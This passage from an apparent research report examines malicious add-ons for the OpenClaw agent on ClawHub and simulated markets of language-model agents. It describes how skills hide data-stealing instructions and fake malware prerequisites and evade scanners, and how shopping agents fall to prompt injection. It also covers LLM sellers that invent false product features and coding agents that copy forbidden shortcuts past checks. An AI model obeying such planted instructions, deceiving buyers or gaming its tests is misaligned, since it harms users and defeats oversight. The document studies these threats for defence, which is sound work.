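American prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud, and a jury deadlocked in 2025. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, prepared a brief supporting acquittal. A federal judge acquitted them on 16 November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The judge found that they had made no material misrepresentation and had not traded on "a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The brothers had falsified some data, but Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* that the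 false data had no effect on the software they exploited.

The case was about taking money from bots, so it didn't decide whether sandwiching ordinary traders is legal. The judge also left open whether the brothers had committed other crimes. Still, a sandwich bot only buys and sells, and makes no false statement to its victim, so the same reasoning would make it hard to convict the bot's owner of fraud. The operator of an agent market could more easily justify punishing such conduct if the market's rules already prohibited it.

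## Malicious add-ons in ClawHub, an open registry for AI agents

ClawHub, the main registry of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, has an operator who can remove malicious add-ons, whereas a public blockchain has no operator who can remove an exploitative bot. ClawHub's record in 2026 is therefore a test of what screening and removal can do.

People run OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to email, WhatsApp, calendars and other accounts so it can act for them. Its add-ons, called skills, tell it how to do new tasks. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, named SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. When a skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, with its owner's access to files, passwords and programs.

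A skill can do harm through plain-English instructions alone. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". The skill contains no malicious code for an antivirus program to find. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) traces 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in confirmed malicious skills to the instruction file and 8.5% to scripts.

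At first, anyone with an account at least one week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could publish on ClawHub, according to *ASTELD*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that no marketplace linked publishers to a verified identity. A banned publisher could return with a new account after a week, or immediately with a spare account that was already old enough.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub at the end of January 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of those came from what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The malicious skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names similar to ClawHub's.

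The ClawHavoc skills included instructions to install a missing "prerequisite", which was malware. On Macs it stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't inspect. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. One of the six malicious skills outside the ClawHavoc campaign posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's private settings to a stranger.

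By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a registry of more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports a higher count from the security company Antiy, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. *SkillGate* (2026) puts those 1,184 at roughly 20% of listed skills, while Koi's February figures give under 8%. Antiy's count may include skills that ClawHub had already deleted, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

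Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* attributes 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency to the campaign, and says that five of the seven most downloaded skills were malicious at the campaign's peak. The installation figure is doubtful because the attackers inflated their download counts. In March, the security company Silverfort found that anyone could raise a skill's count without logging in, and used this flaw to push a test skill to the top of the rankings. OpenClaw agents that chose their own tools then favoured it.

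### What got past the new screening

ClawHub responded in February by removing the skills and screening new ones. It sends files to VirusTotal, which checks them with about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. A system called ClawScan also uses a language model to review each skill. Users can't download skills classed as malicious.

Most of the crude first-wave attacks had gone by April, when Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 skills. But Tencent also found a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks and could give an attacker control of a computer. The skill posed as a data recovery tool and fetched its harmful commands from the attacker's server only when it ran, so a scanner could find little beforehand.

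Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. One contained a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. Another security company had exposed that skill in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. On 17 May, an account published two others, which used the ClawHavoc method with new malware and a new server.

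The other two contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice and steered users to products that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency to buy a new token, which the add-on's operator had bought first at the lowest price. Both fit the definition of exploitation, but antivirus engines don't look for schemes like these. ClawHub deleted all five add-ons after Unit 42 reported them.

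ClawHub announced in June that the chip company NVIDIA would help to screen skills. In a case of impersonation the same month, 23 of 1,508 add-ons used names that made them look official, according to *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief from DoNews. There was no evidence of malicious code, and ClawHub removed the 23 add-ons within two days of the disclosure. Underhill (2026) also covers the case in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*.

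Attackers were active on other registries too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh, reported in August, in which attackers copied popular skills, waited for people to install the copies, and only then added instructions to steal passwords. One family of copies reached 1.7 million installs, including repeat installs by the same people. Screening only at publication would have missed these skills.

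In November, the security company Acronis reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills (Pogorelec, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026). Pogorelec doesn't say when they were uploaded, so many may be from the first wave. Later that month, researchers found malware in 487 public GitHub repositories, most of them copies of other repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) dates the start of that campaign to July. One copy had passed three security scans and was still listed on skills.sh, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

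### Why estimates range from 12% to 0.16%

Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. The table includes a scan by the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*) and one by OpenClaw and NVIDIA researchers (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

| Study | Date of data (2026) | Source of skills | Skills | Malicious | Share | How the researchers decided |
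|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | about 1 February | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | A researcher validated each finding |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | Mostly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Checked some of the flagged skills by hand |
| Koi, update | 16 February | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Liu and colleagues | January | Two indexes of GitHub skills | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Ran suspects and watched what they did |
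| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | ClawHub | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Used ClawHub's automated verdicts |

The highest figure is about 75 times the lowest, mostly because of two prolific attackers. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's count drops to 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%. One attacker made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, each imitating a different brand. Without those 85, their share drops to 0.07%, and Koi's is only about three times as high.

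The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of how many people are cheating. Yang and colleagues started with the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and had 193 left after removing duplicates. The twelve accounts behind the 1,184 skills would be less than 0.1% of the 15,427 publishers that Tencent counted in April.

Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, so the date can't explain why Snyk's figure of 1.9% is so much lower than Koi's. Snyk's detectors raised critical alerts on 534 skills, or 13.4%, but its researchers didn't have time to check them all by hand, so the 1.9% is a minimum.

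Liu and colleagues used a stricter test. A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates, and they ran each one on an isolated system with fake passwords as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed any attack that waited longer. In a sample of 413 rejected candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't gone off in that time. If every such candidate were malicious, the malicious share would be about 4%. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 and agreed that only 95 were malicious, which would lower the share to 0.10%.

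The kind of registry probably matters too. The two that Liu and colleagues studied list skills collected from GitHub, including many that nobody was promoting, but ClawHavoc's publishers uploaded theirs to ClawHub, where OpenClaw users look for add-ons.

### Malicious or merely vulnerable

Many of the more alarming figures include skills that endanger users without being designed to exploit them, such as a skill whose developer left a password in a script. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, without separating attacks from developers' mistakes.

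Yang and colleagues classify skills by intent as well as harm. They call a skill malicious if its author meant to compromise users, risky if the author's purpose was legitimate but the skill could do damage, and suspicious if the author's purpose is unclear. They class all other skills as benign. ClawHub's own category of malicious skills is broader and includes a browser tool that openly helps users get past tests meant to keep bots out, even though it harms website owners rather than the people who install it.

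Vulnerable skills still matter because attackers can exploit them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a site for AI agents, that downloads new, unreviewed instructions every few hours. They found no attack, but whoever controlled the site could have sent instructions to agents belonging to its 1.5 million users. Requiring updates to pass through the registry would address the danger more directly than banning every skill of this kind, which would inconvenience many honest developers.

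### OpenClaw's detectors rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared three detectors on the same 67,453 skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them, and a program that searches for dangerous patterns in code and text flagged 6.57%. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which also uses a language model to assess what a skill could do, flagged 48.71%. More than half of all skills were flagged by at least one detector, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one.

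All three detectors flagged 468 of the same skills, or 0.69%. If each had flagged skills independently at its own rate, the expected overlap would have been about 0.25%. Koc and colleagues argue that the detectors look for different things, so a registry needs several. VirusTotal recognises known malware, while SkillSpector mostly flags skills that have more power than they need or whose behaviour is poorly explained.

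One of their main pieces of evidence is weak, however. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub classed as malicious, compared with 150 for VirusTotal. But the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so the low figure doesn't measure how well SkillSpector detects malware.

The verdicts also need caution, because a language model issues them after seeing the detectors' results and people have not systematically checked them. Koc and colleagues decline to estimate how common malicious skills are. ClawHub labeled another 25,504 skills, or 37.8%, "suspicious", meaning that users should review them before trusting them. One of these, a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer, could also receive commands through channels that its description didn't properly explain.

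### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be right about most skills and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags. The best one that Yang and colleagues tested, skill-vetter running on the Qwen3.6 language model, caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.3% are malicious and the rest are benign:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
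|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 279 | 21 | 300 |
| Benign skills | 6,281 | 93,419 | 99,700 |
| All skills | 6,560 | 93,440 | 100,000 |

Only about one in 24 flagged skills is malicious. If 11.9% of all skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, the same detector would be correct for two in three flagged skills. Success against the first wave therefore makes each later flag less likely to be correct, even if the detector is as good as before.

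If 0.3% of skills are malicious, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.28% of benign skills if half its alarms are to be correct. ClawHub's own rule-based detector may meet that limit, since it blocked none of the 591 benign skills in the tests. But it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, and at that rate it would catch about 22 of the 300.

Another option is to block a skill only when two detectors agree. If both were as good as skill-vetter and made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag 259 malicious skills and 396 benign ones, so about 40% of alarms would be correct. But real detectors often make similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that over a third of the false-positive findings they analysed involved access to passwords or local data, which many benign skills need. For example, detectors blocked one phone-call service for sending its access key to the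 company that had issued it. Requiring agreement would also let through malware that only one detector can recognise.

Laboratory tests may understate how often SkillSpector flags benign skills. When it used a language model in the tests, it wrongly flagged between 7% and 22% of them, depending on the model. On ClawHub, Yang and colleagues found that its reports advised against installing 45.8% of skills. Unless a large share of ClawHub is malicious, most of those warnings are wrong, and users who see them on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

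At the prices that Yang and colleagues give, checking all 100,000 skills with skill-vetter would cost about $116. But manually reviewing the 6,560 flagged skills, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 1,100 hours. The registry can pay for that review, block thousands of honest developers, or leave the flagged skills up with a warning and let users take the risk. ClawHub has mostly chosen the last option for skills it considers suspicious.

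### Arrivals and time to removal

To apply entry-removal balance to ClawHub, we need the number of malicious skills that arrive each day and their average survival time. Koi's count of malicious skills rose by 483 in about 15 days in February, or 32 a day. ClawHub was growing by around 520 skills a day over the same period, so about 6% of new skills were malicious, although Koi may have counted some older ones it had missed. The growth figure is consistent with a chart in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, the web version of Snyk's study, which shows daily uploads reaching several hundred by early February.

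Survival times are much harder to find. By 5 February, ClawHub had removed all but eight of the 76 malicious skills that Snyk identified. The padded skill that Unit 42 described lasted at least six weeks after it was exposed. Liu and colleagues reported their 157 skills to the registries that listed them, and 147 were gone within 30 days. That period excludes the time each skill was available before it was reported, and a skill that nobody reports could last much longer.

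Suppose 32 malicious skills arrive each day and last for ten days, so the registry holds 320 at any time. If screening blocks 93% of them on arrival, but the 2.24 a day that get through are harder to spot and last for 60 days, the registry would still hold about 134. That is a reduction of only 58%, so finding the survivors sooner deserves almost as much attention as blocking new uploads.

Several of the detectors are open source, so an attacker can test a skill privately and revise it until it passes. An attacker who can make skills automatically may instead upload more of them without revising any. Tencent found one account that had published 955 skills in three months. Those skills weren't necessarily malicious, but the number suggests that another attempt may take little effort.

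### A decline with repeated surges

The malicious share of ClawHub's add-ons appears to have fallen from 11.9% at the start of February to 7.7% in mid-February and 0.3% at the end of May. The number of malicious add-ons also fell, from 824 to 206, while the registry grew sixfold. Differences in method could explain part of the decline, but it is probably real, because Tencent and Unit 42 both found that most of the early malware was gone.

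The size of the malicious minority is uncertain because the May figure includes only skills that ClawHub had recognised as malicious. Users can't download those, so the danger comes mainly from malicious skills that ClawHub missed. A registry with worse detectors would report fewer malicious skills even if it had just as many.

ClawHub shows little sign of a stable mix of honest and malicious add-ons. If malicious add-ons naturally settled at around 12% of the market, their share should have climbed back after the February purge, but by May it apparently hadn't. Attacks have come in waves, some on other registries. It isn't clear whether the later attackers had moved from ClawHub or were new, so these waves are only weak evidence of displacement.

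Most published counts come from companies that sell or promote security tools, and each company chose its own definition and date. A better measure would be a random sample of skills that the same reviewers check every month by the same rules. The sample would have to be large, because if 0.3% of skills were malicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain about three, and chance could make that anything from none to seven. Reviewers could save work by checking a larger share of flagged skills than of unflagged ones, provided they adjusted the estimate for this.

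ClawHub's operators could also publish the upload and removal dates of every malicious skill, including deleted ones, along with the number of installs and which accounts seem to be linked. This would show whether fewer attackers are arriving or ClawHub is removing their skills faster. To test for a stable mixture, the operators could stop accepting new publishers for a month and see whether established ones turned to exploitation. As the skills.sh campaign shows, some apparently honest publishers may have planned to attack from the start, which complicates this test.

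## Simulated markets of language-model agents

In a simulated market, researchers can change one rule at a time and count every fraud. They can, for example, close the market to newcomers and see whether established publishers turn to exploitation. ClawHub's operators could hardly close their registry for a month to run the same test.

### Eight sets of rules and a growing number of cheats

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated barter market of 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make only one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to trade to earn anything. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The instructions told every agent to maximise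 its own earnings and said that it had no obligation to cooperate. Agents could exchange messages and see how their past partners had behaved, but each could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours.

The first 50 of the 200 rounds involved only the original 18 agents, which Ng and Shen call honest although they were free to cheat. The researchers then added programs that always cheated: four at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151. From round 151, these programs made up 16 of the 34 agents, or 47%. Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules. The table shows what the average honest agent earned.

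| Rules | How they work | Rounds 1–50, no planted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 47% cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral party carries out both sides of a trade if both traders ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A regulator warns, fines and finally suspends offenders | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
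| Communication only | No formal rules | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Traders can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for every agent | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims pay 1 to complain, and convicted cheats pay 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 away from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

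Mediation worked best, 29% ahead of communication alone, while a public reputation score left honest agents worse off than no formal rules. The cheats did surprisingly little damage. With communication alone, honest agents earned 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although nearly half the market was cheating by then. Honest agents could remember who had cheated them and stop trading with those agents.

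Some rules seem to have reduced honest agents' earnings more than the cheats did. Before the first planted cheat arrived, agents in the market with sanctions earned 41% less than those in the market with communication but no formal rules. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, in which each agent prefers to let others pay for punishment. Free-riding can't explain the gap, because a market where nobody punished anyone would have worked like the one without formal rules. Either agents punished each other heavily or the run went badly by chance.

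Mediation also took its lead early. It finished 347 units ahead of communication alone, and would have finished 164 ahead if its lead had stayed as it was in the first 50 rounds. Roughly half of its advantage therefore seems unrelated to the planted cheats.

### Why prevention beat punishment

Under mediation, agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. If both sides of a trade then used the mediator, it exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither could cheat. The mediator was free, and agents used it for 58% of trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other 42%, perhaps because a trader who distrusted an offer could insist on mediation.

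Punishment comes after the victim has lost the goods, and an agent that pays to impose it gets nothing back, while everyone else benefits from a safer market. In the market with a court, a victim who won a case gained 2 after the filing fee and one who lost was down 3, so filing was profitable on average only if the chance of winning was above 60%. The court could check a public record of trades, so genuine victims should usually have won, but agents rarely filed cases.

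Contracts failed mainly because they were cumbersome. Agents rejected or ignored 30% of the 4,817 proposed contracts, and signatories broke 21% of those that fell due. The market completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone.

The mediator in this simulation was free and incorruptible, and it could verify every delivery because the goods were identical units that software could count. A real mediator can confirm that a seller delivered a file but may not be able to tell whether the work is good. It could also steal what it holds, as several darknet market operators did, and it would probably charge a fee. The average honest agent earned about 1.7 more per round with mediation than with communication alone, so a fee above that would have wiped out the benefit.

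### Saboteurs who spread suspicion

Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation with saboteurs that used DeepSeek-V3 to write their messages. They tested six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. With the first version, honest agents earned 14% more than they had with the simple cheats. The sixth and most damaging version cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, to 1,350.

These saboteurs sent tempting offers they never meant to honour and turned honest agents against each other. A typical message mentioned a real trade between two agents, then suggested that one of them was saving its best offers for somebody else. The recipient could check that the trade had happened but had no way to check the alleged motive. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

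Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it, because honest agents still earned a positive amount in every round. That is a weak standard for success. The researchers also sent the saboteurs only into markets with mediation, so nobody knows how the other rules would have fared. The saboteurs cheated in every trade, which soon exposed them. A more patient saboteur, like the Silk Road seller Tony76, would trade honestly at first and then cheat partners who trusted it enough to skip the mediator.

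Each result comes from one run with one language model. The first saboteurs' 14% increase is as large as the sixth version's 13.3% reduction, so chance may produce differences of that size. Mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring could be luck, although its 29% lead over communication alone is more convincing. Because the researchers fixed the number of planted cheats, the experiment measures how much harm a given number does under each set of rules, but it can't show what share of cheats a market would settle at.

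### Buyers that accept the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examines how easily sellers can mislead shopping agents. The simulated market, built at Microsoft, had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, ask their agents about prices and facilities, and pay for an order. Other tests used building contractors instead of restaurants.

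In the manipulation tests, a business added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its rivals or a prompt injection to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, though the most aggressive injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often diverted every payment to the manipulator. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models, but many owners will keep using old or cheap ones.

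Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. This rewards sellers for speed instead of quality, so a fast dishonest seller could beat a slower honest one. In one test, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

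In the inspection game, fraud levels off because buyers check more as it spreads. Bansal and colleagues' agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so they wouldn't have become warier as manipulation became more common. Real buyers' agents might behave the same way unless their developers let them remember past frauds or learn about frauds against other buyers.

### Fraudsters who work together

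*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a simulated social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters. The fraudsters posted scams, commented on each other's posts and tried to persuade users in private chats to send money. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of users when they could coordinate privately and 17% when they could not. One owner coordinating many accounts can therefore do much more harm than the same number of accounts run independently.

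The fraud rate also depended on the victims' model. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users running on a mid-sized Qwen model, 4% of those on a larger Qwen model and 1% of those on DeepSeek-V3. In a real market, buyers' cheap or outdated agents could sustain exploiters, as opponents that never fought back could in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation.

Ren and colleagues also kept the number of fraudsters at ten while adding users, which gives a rough test of frequency dependence. The fraudsters defrauded 12 of 100 users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and seven of 500 (1.4%). If competition for victims limits fraud, each fraudster should do better as fraudsters become rarer. Fraudsters averaged more victims each when the network grew to 200 users, but fewer when it grew to 500. One possible reason is that scams take longer to spread through a larger network, as they did in another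 of the study's tests. The results are noisy, since the study reports rates between 11% and 15% for what appears to be the same basic setting.

Warning labels were the least effective defence, reducing the share of users defrauded from 15% to 10%. A monitoring agent that banned suspicious accounts reduced it to 3%, catching about three quarters of the fraudsters and accusing no innocent users. When all ordinary users shared warnings about fraud, the share fell to 2%, and it was nearly as low when only half did. However, the simulation had a fixed set of agents, so banned fraudsters didn't return under new names, as they often could in an open market.

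### Why results on reputation conflict

Mediation also had an advantage in a second set of experiments with more models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if all cooperate. A score of 0% means that players earned what they would if everyone cheated, and 100% means that they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after replicator dynamics made the more successful models more common.

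| Rules | Average result | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts worked much better here than in Ng and Shen's market, probably because they were simpler to use. Players voted on one contract for the whole game, and its payments took effect automatically once everyone accepted it. Ng and Shen's traders had to negotiate separate contracts with each partner and could still break them.

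Reputation worked poorly in both studies. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, players met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in recent rounds. They cheated 80–100% of the time against partners who had just cheated. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation couldn't motivate honesty.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. According to Ng and Shen, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that cooperation rose from 19% to 85% when agents tracked each other's reputations and could cut links to cheats. Similarly, in Ng and Shen's own results, agents that could see reputation scores and change partners earned 22% more than agents that could only see the scores.

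The likely explanation is that reputation helps mainly when agents can use it to choose partners. Tewolde and colleagues' players couldn't refuse a partner, so they could punish a cheater only by cheating in return, which damaged their own records. Feldman and Chuang found the same flaw in a rating system that penalizes people for refusing to help suspicious strangers. Giving the models information about their partners' past partners made the results worse, even though it should help them tell justified punishment from cheating. The models may have handled the longer histories badly.

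Ng and Shen's scoring method probably made things worse for honest agents. Every agent started with a perfect 1.0, so newcomers didn't have to earn trust. Each trade counted for a tenth of the new score, so a newcomer who cheated five times in a row would still have 0.59. This leniency toward newcomers doesn't explain why honest agents did poorly in the first 50 rounds, before any newcomers had arrived.

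### Penalties based on unreliable complaints

A market operator usually doesn't know which sellers are lying and has to rely on complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. In their simulation, language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues and competed for buyers. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features the models added were false, even when the models were instructed to be honest.

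The operator reduces a seller's rating by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

whenever the complaint rate D is above a threshold τ, and not at all when it is below. Here r is the seller's current rating and c sets the overall severity. A positive λ makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers, because buyers are less likely to question what those sellers say. The threshold protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. They kept all their sales under this penalty, but only 91% under one that simply rose with the number of complaints.

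The penalty protected buyers by reducing liars' sales, but on its own it barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when they also received a short note after each drop in their rating, with an instruction to reconsider what they had just changed. When the note stayed in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. The operator of an open market can't insert such a note into a stranger's agent, but the agent's owner could, and might want to because lying now reduces sales.

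The threshold also lets careful liars mislead some buyers without penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers and 55% of misled buyers complain, and the threshold is 7.5%. A seller who misleads 5% of buyers gets a complaint rate of exactly 7.5% and is not penalised. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational liar could cause a harm rate of 2.3% in their main setting, and 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. When language models tried to stay just under the threshold, they lied too much and lost their ratings. A liar with better judgement could continue indefinitely. A threshold that allows for honest sellers' bad luck therefore sets a minimum level of exploitation, as the cost of checking does in the inspection game.

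### When successful agents multiply

Experiments so far have fixed which agents are in the market. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used replicator dynamics to calculate which kinds of agent would take over. Their agents wrote programs to play games on their behalf, and each could study its opponent's code from earlier rounds. All ran on the model Kimi K2, with one of three sets of instructions: maximise their score, do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helped.

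In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, players could take each other's coins. The player who took a coin gained 1 point, and the other player lost 2. Agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting point and eliminated both other types. Neither game produced a lasting mixture of honest and deceptive agents.

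A one-off purge could work in a market with two stable outcomes. Deceptive agents in such a market do worse as they become rarer, so removing enough of them would tip the market towards honesty for good. A large influx of deceptive agents could also permanently ruin an honest market of this kind. In the invented market that settles at 10% exploiters, a purge fails because each remaining exploiter does better when there are fewer of them.

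Replicator dynamics led to almost complete cooperation under Tewolde and colleagues' rules for mediation, contracts and repeated games. This result is encouraging, but it covers only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did include deceptive agents, but their players revealed their code, which a real scammer would hide.

### How copying could create a majority of cheats

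Under replicator dynamics, exploitation spreads when its payoff is above average. In Vaid's experiments, coding agents copied a forbidden shortcut from each other. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each network of 256 agents. On one problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later.

A rough calculation shows where this could lead. Suppose each agent sees what six others, picked at random, did in the last round. It cheats with a probability of 44% if at least one of them cheated and 2% if none did, as in those networks. If x is the share of agents that cheated last time, the share in the next round is

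0.02 + 0.42 × (1 − (1 − x)⁶).

Starting from 2%, the share rises to about 7%, 16%, 30% and 39% in successive rounds and levels off at 42%. In teams that saw accepted work, the rates were 94% after an accepted shortcut and 4% after only honest work. With these rates, the share levels off at about 94%. A tiny minority can therefore become a majority if agents copy what they see more than half the time.

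This calculation does not include profit. In the invented market that settles at 10%, exploiters would lose about 1 per encounter if they made up 42% of agents, while honest agents would earn about 2. Agents would have abandoned exploitation long before it reached that share if they copied the highest earners, but not if they copied whatever others seemed to get away with.

Some evidence also suggests that cheating does not spread without limit. In Vaid's study, where about 80% of all agents ran on a single model, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them. Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut often cheated on their next problem too, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. Restarting agents regularly might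 therefore limit the spread.

Exploiting a trading partner differs from cheating on a test because the partner loses money and can refuse to deal with the cheat again or warn others. Vaid's agents also had no honest way to pass their test, whereas traders can usually earn something honestly. But both kinds of cheat break a rule for a reward, and an "accepted" label resembles a completed sale or a listing that moderators have left up. Ng and Shen's traders were told to be selfish and saw up to 16 cheats at work, yet in the market with mediation they don't seem to have copied them. They had also seen other agents learn to avoid cheats.

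Visible punishment may not be enough to stop agents from copying exploitative behavior. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the shortcuts, but 34% of the agents that saw the shortcuts still copied them. If a market publishes detailed records of banned scams, some of its agents could learn the methods from those records.

### What rules cannot enforce

Ng and Shen cite a theorem from *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang and colleagues, 2026). The theorem applies to self-interested agents with incomplete contracts, which can't specify and enforce everything that matters. By this theorem, no set of rules can completely close the gap between what such agents achieve in equilibrium and the best they could achieve together.

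Suppose a seller can do extra work that costs 2 and is worth 5 to the buyer, but nobody can prove whether the seller did it. No contract can reward the work directly, so a selfish seller skips it and the two miss out on a joint gain of 3. A seller who valued the buyer's gain at more than 40% of its own would do the work. Huang and colleagues likewise found that agents that care about the group's welfare can prevent such losses where rules alone can't.

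This is consistent with the near-perfect cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games, because contracts there could cover every possible move, while most work people would hire agents to do is harder to specify. An open market also can't require strangers to run considerate agents, and such agents may not last without protection. When Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to games with no special rules, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out.

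The gap in the theorem could come from a minority of exploitative agents, or just as well from every agent doing slightly worse work than it promised. In the second case, banning the worst offenders would do little to narrow the gap.

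## Identity, reputation and deposits in AI agent registries

Mediation did well in the simulated markets partly because the mediator was free and incorruptible. Developers are trying to give real AI agents similar protection on public blockchains. Three standards cover most of what an agent needs to trade with strangers: ERC-8004 for names and ratings, x402 for payments and ERC-8183 for escrow.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was proposed in August 2025, and its first registries opened on Ethereum in January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The reputation registry stores ratings from people and other agents. A validation registry would store independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who puts up a deposit and runs the job again. *Can Trustless Agents Be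 Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on the three networks it studied by mid-May 2026.

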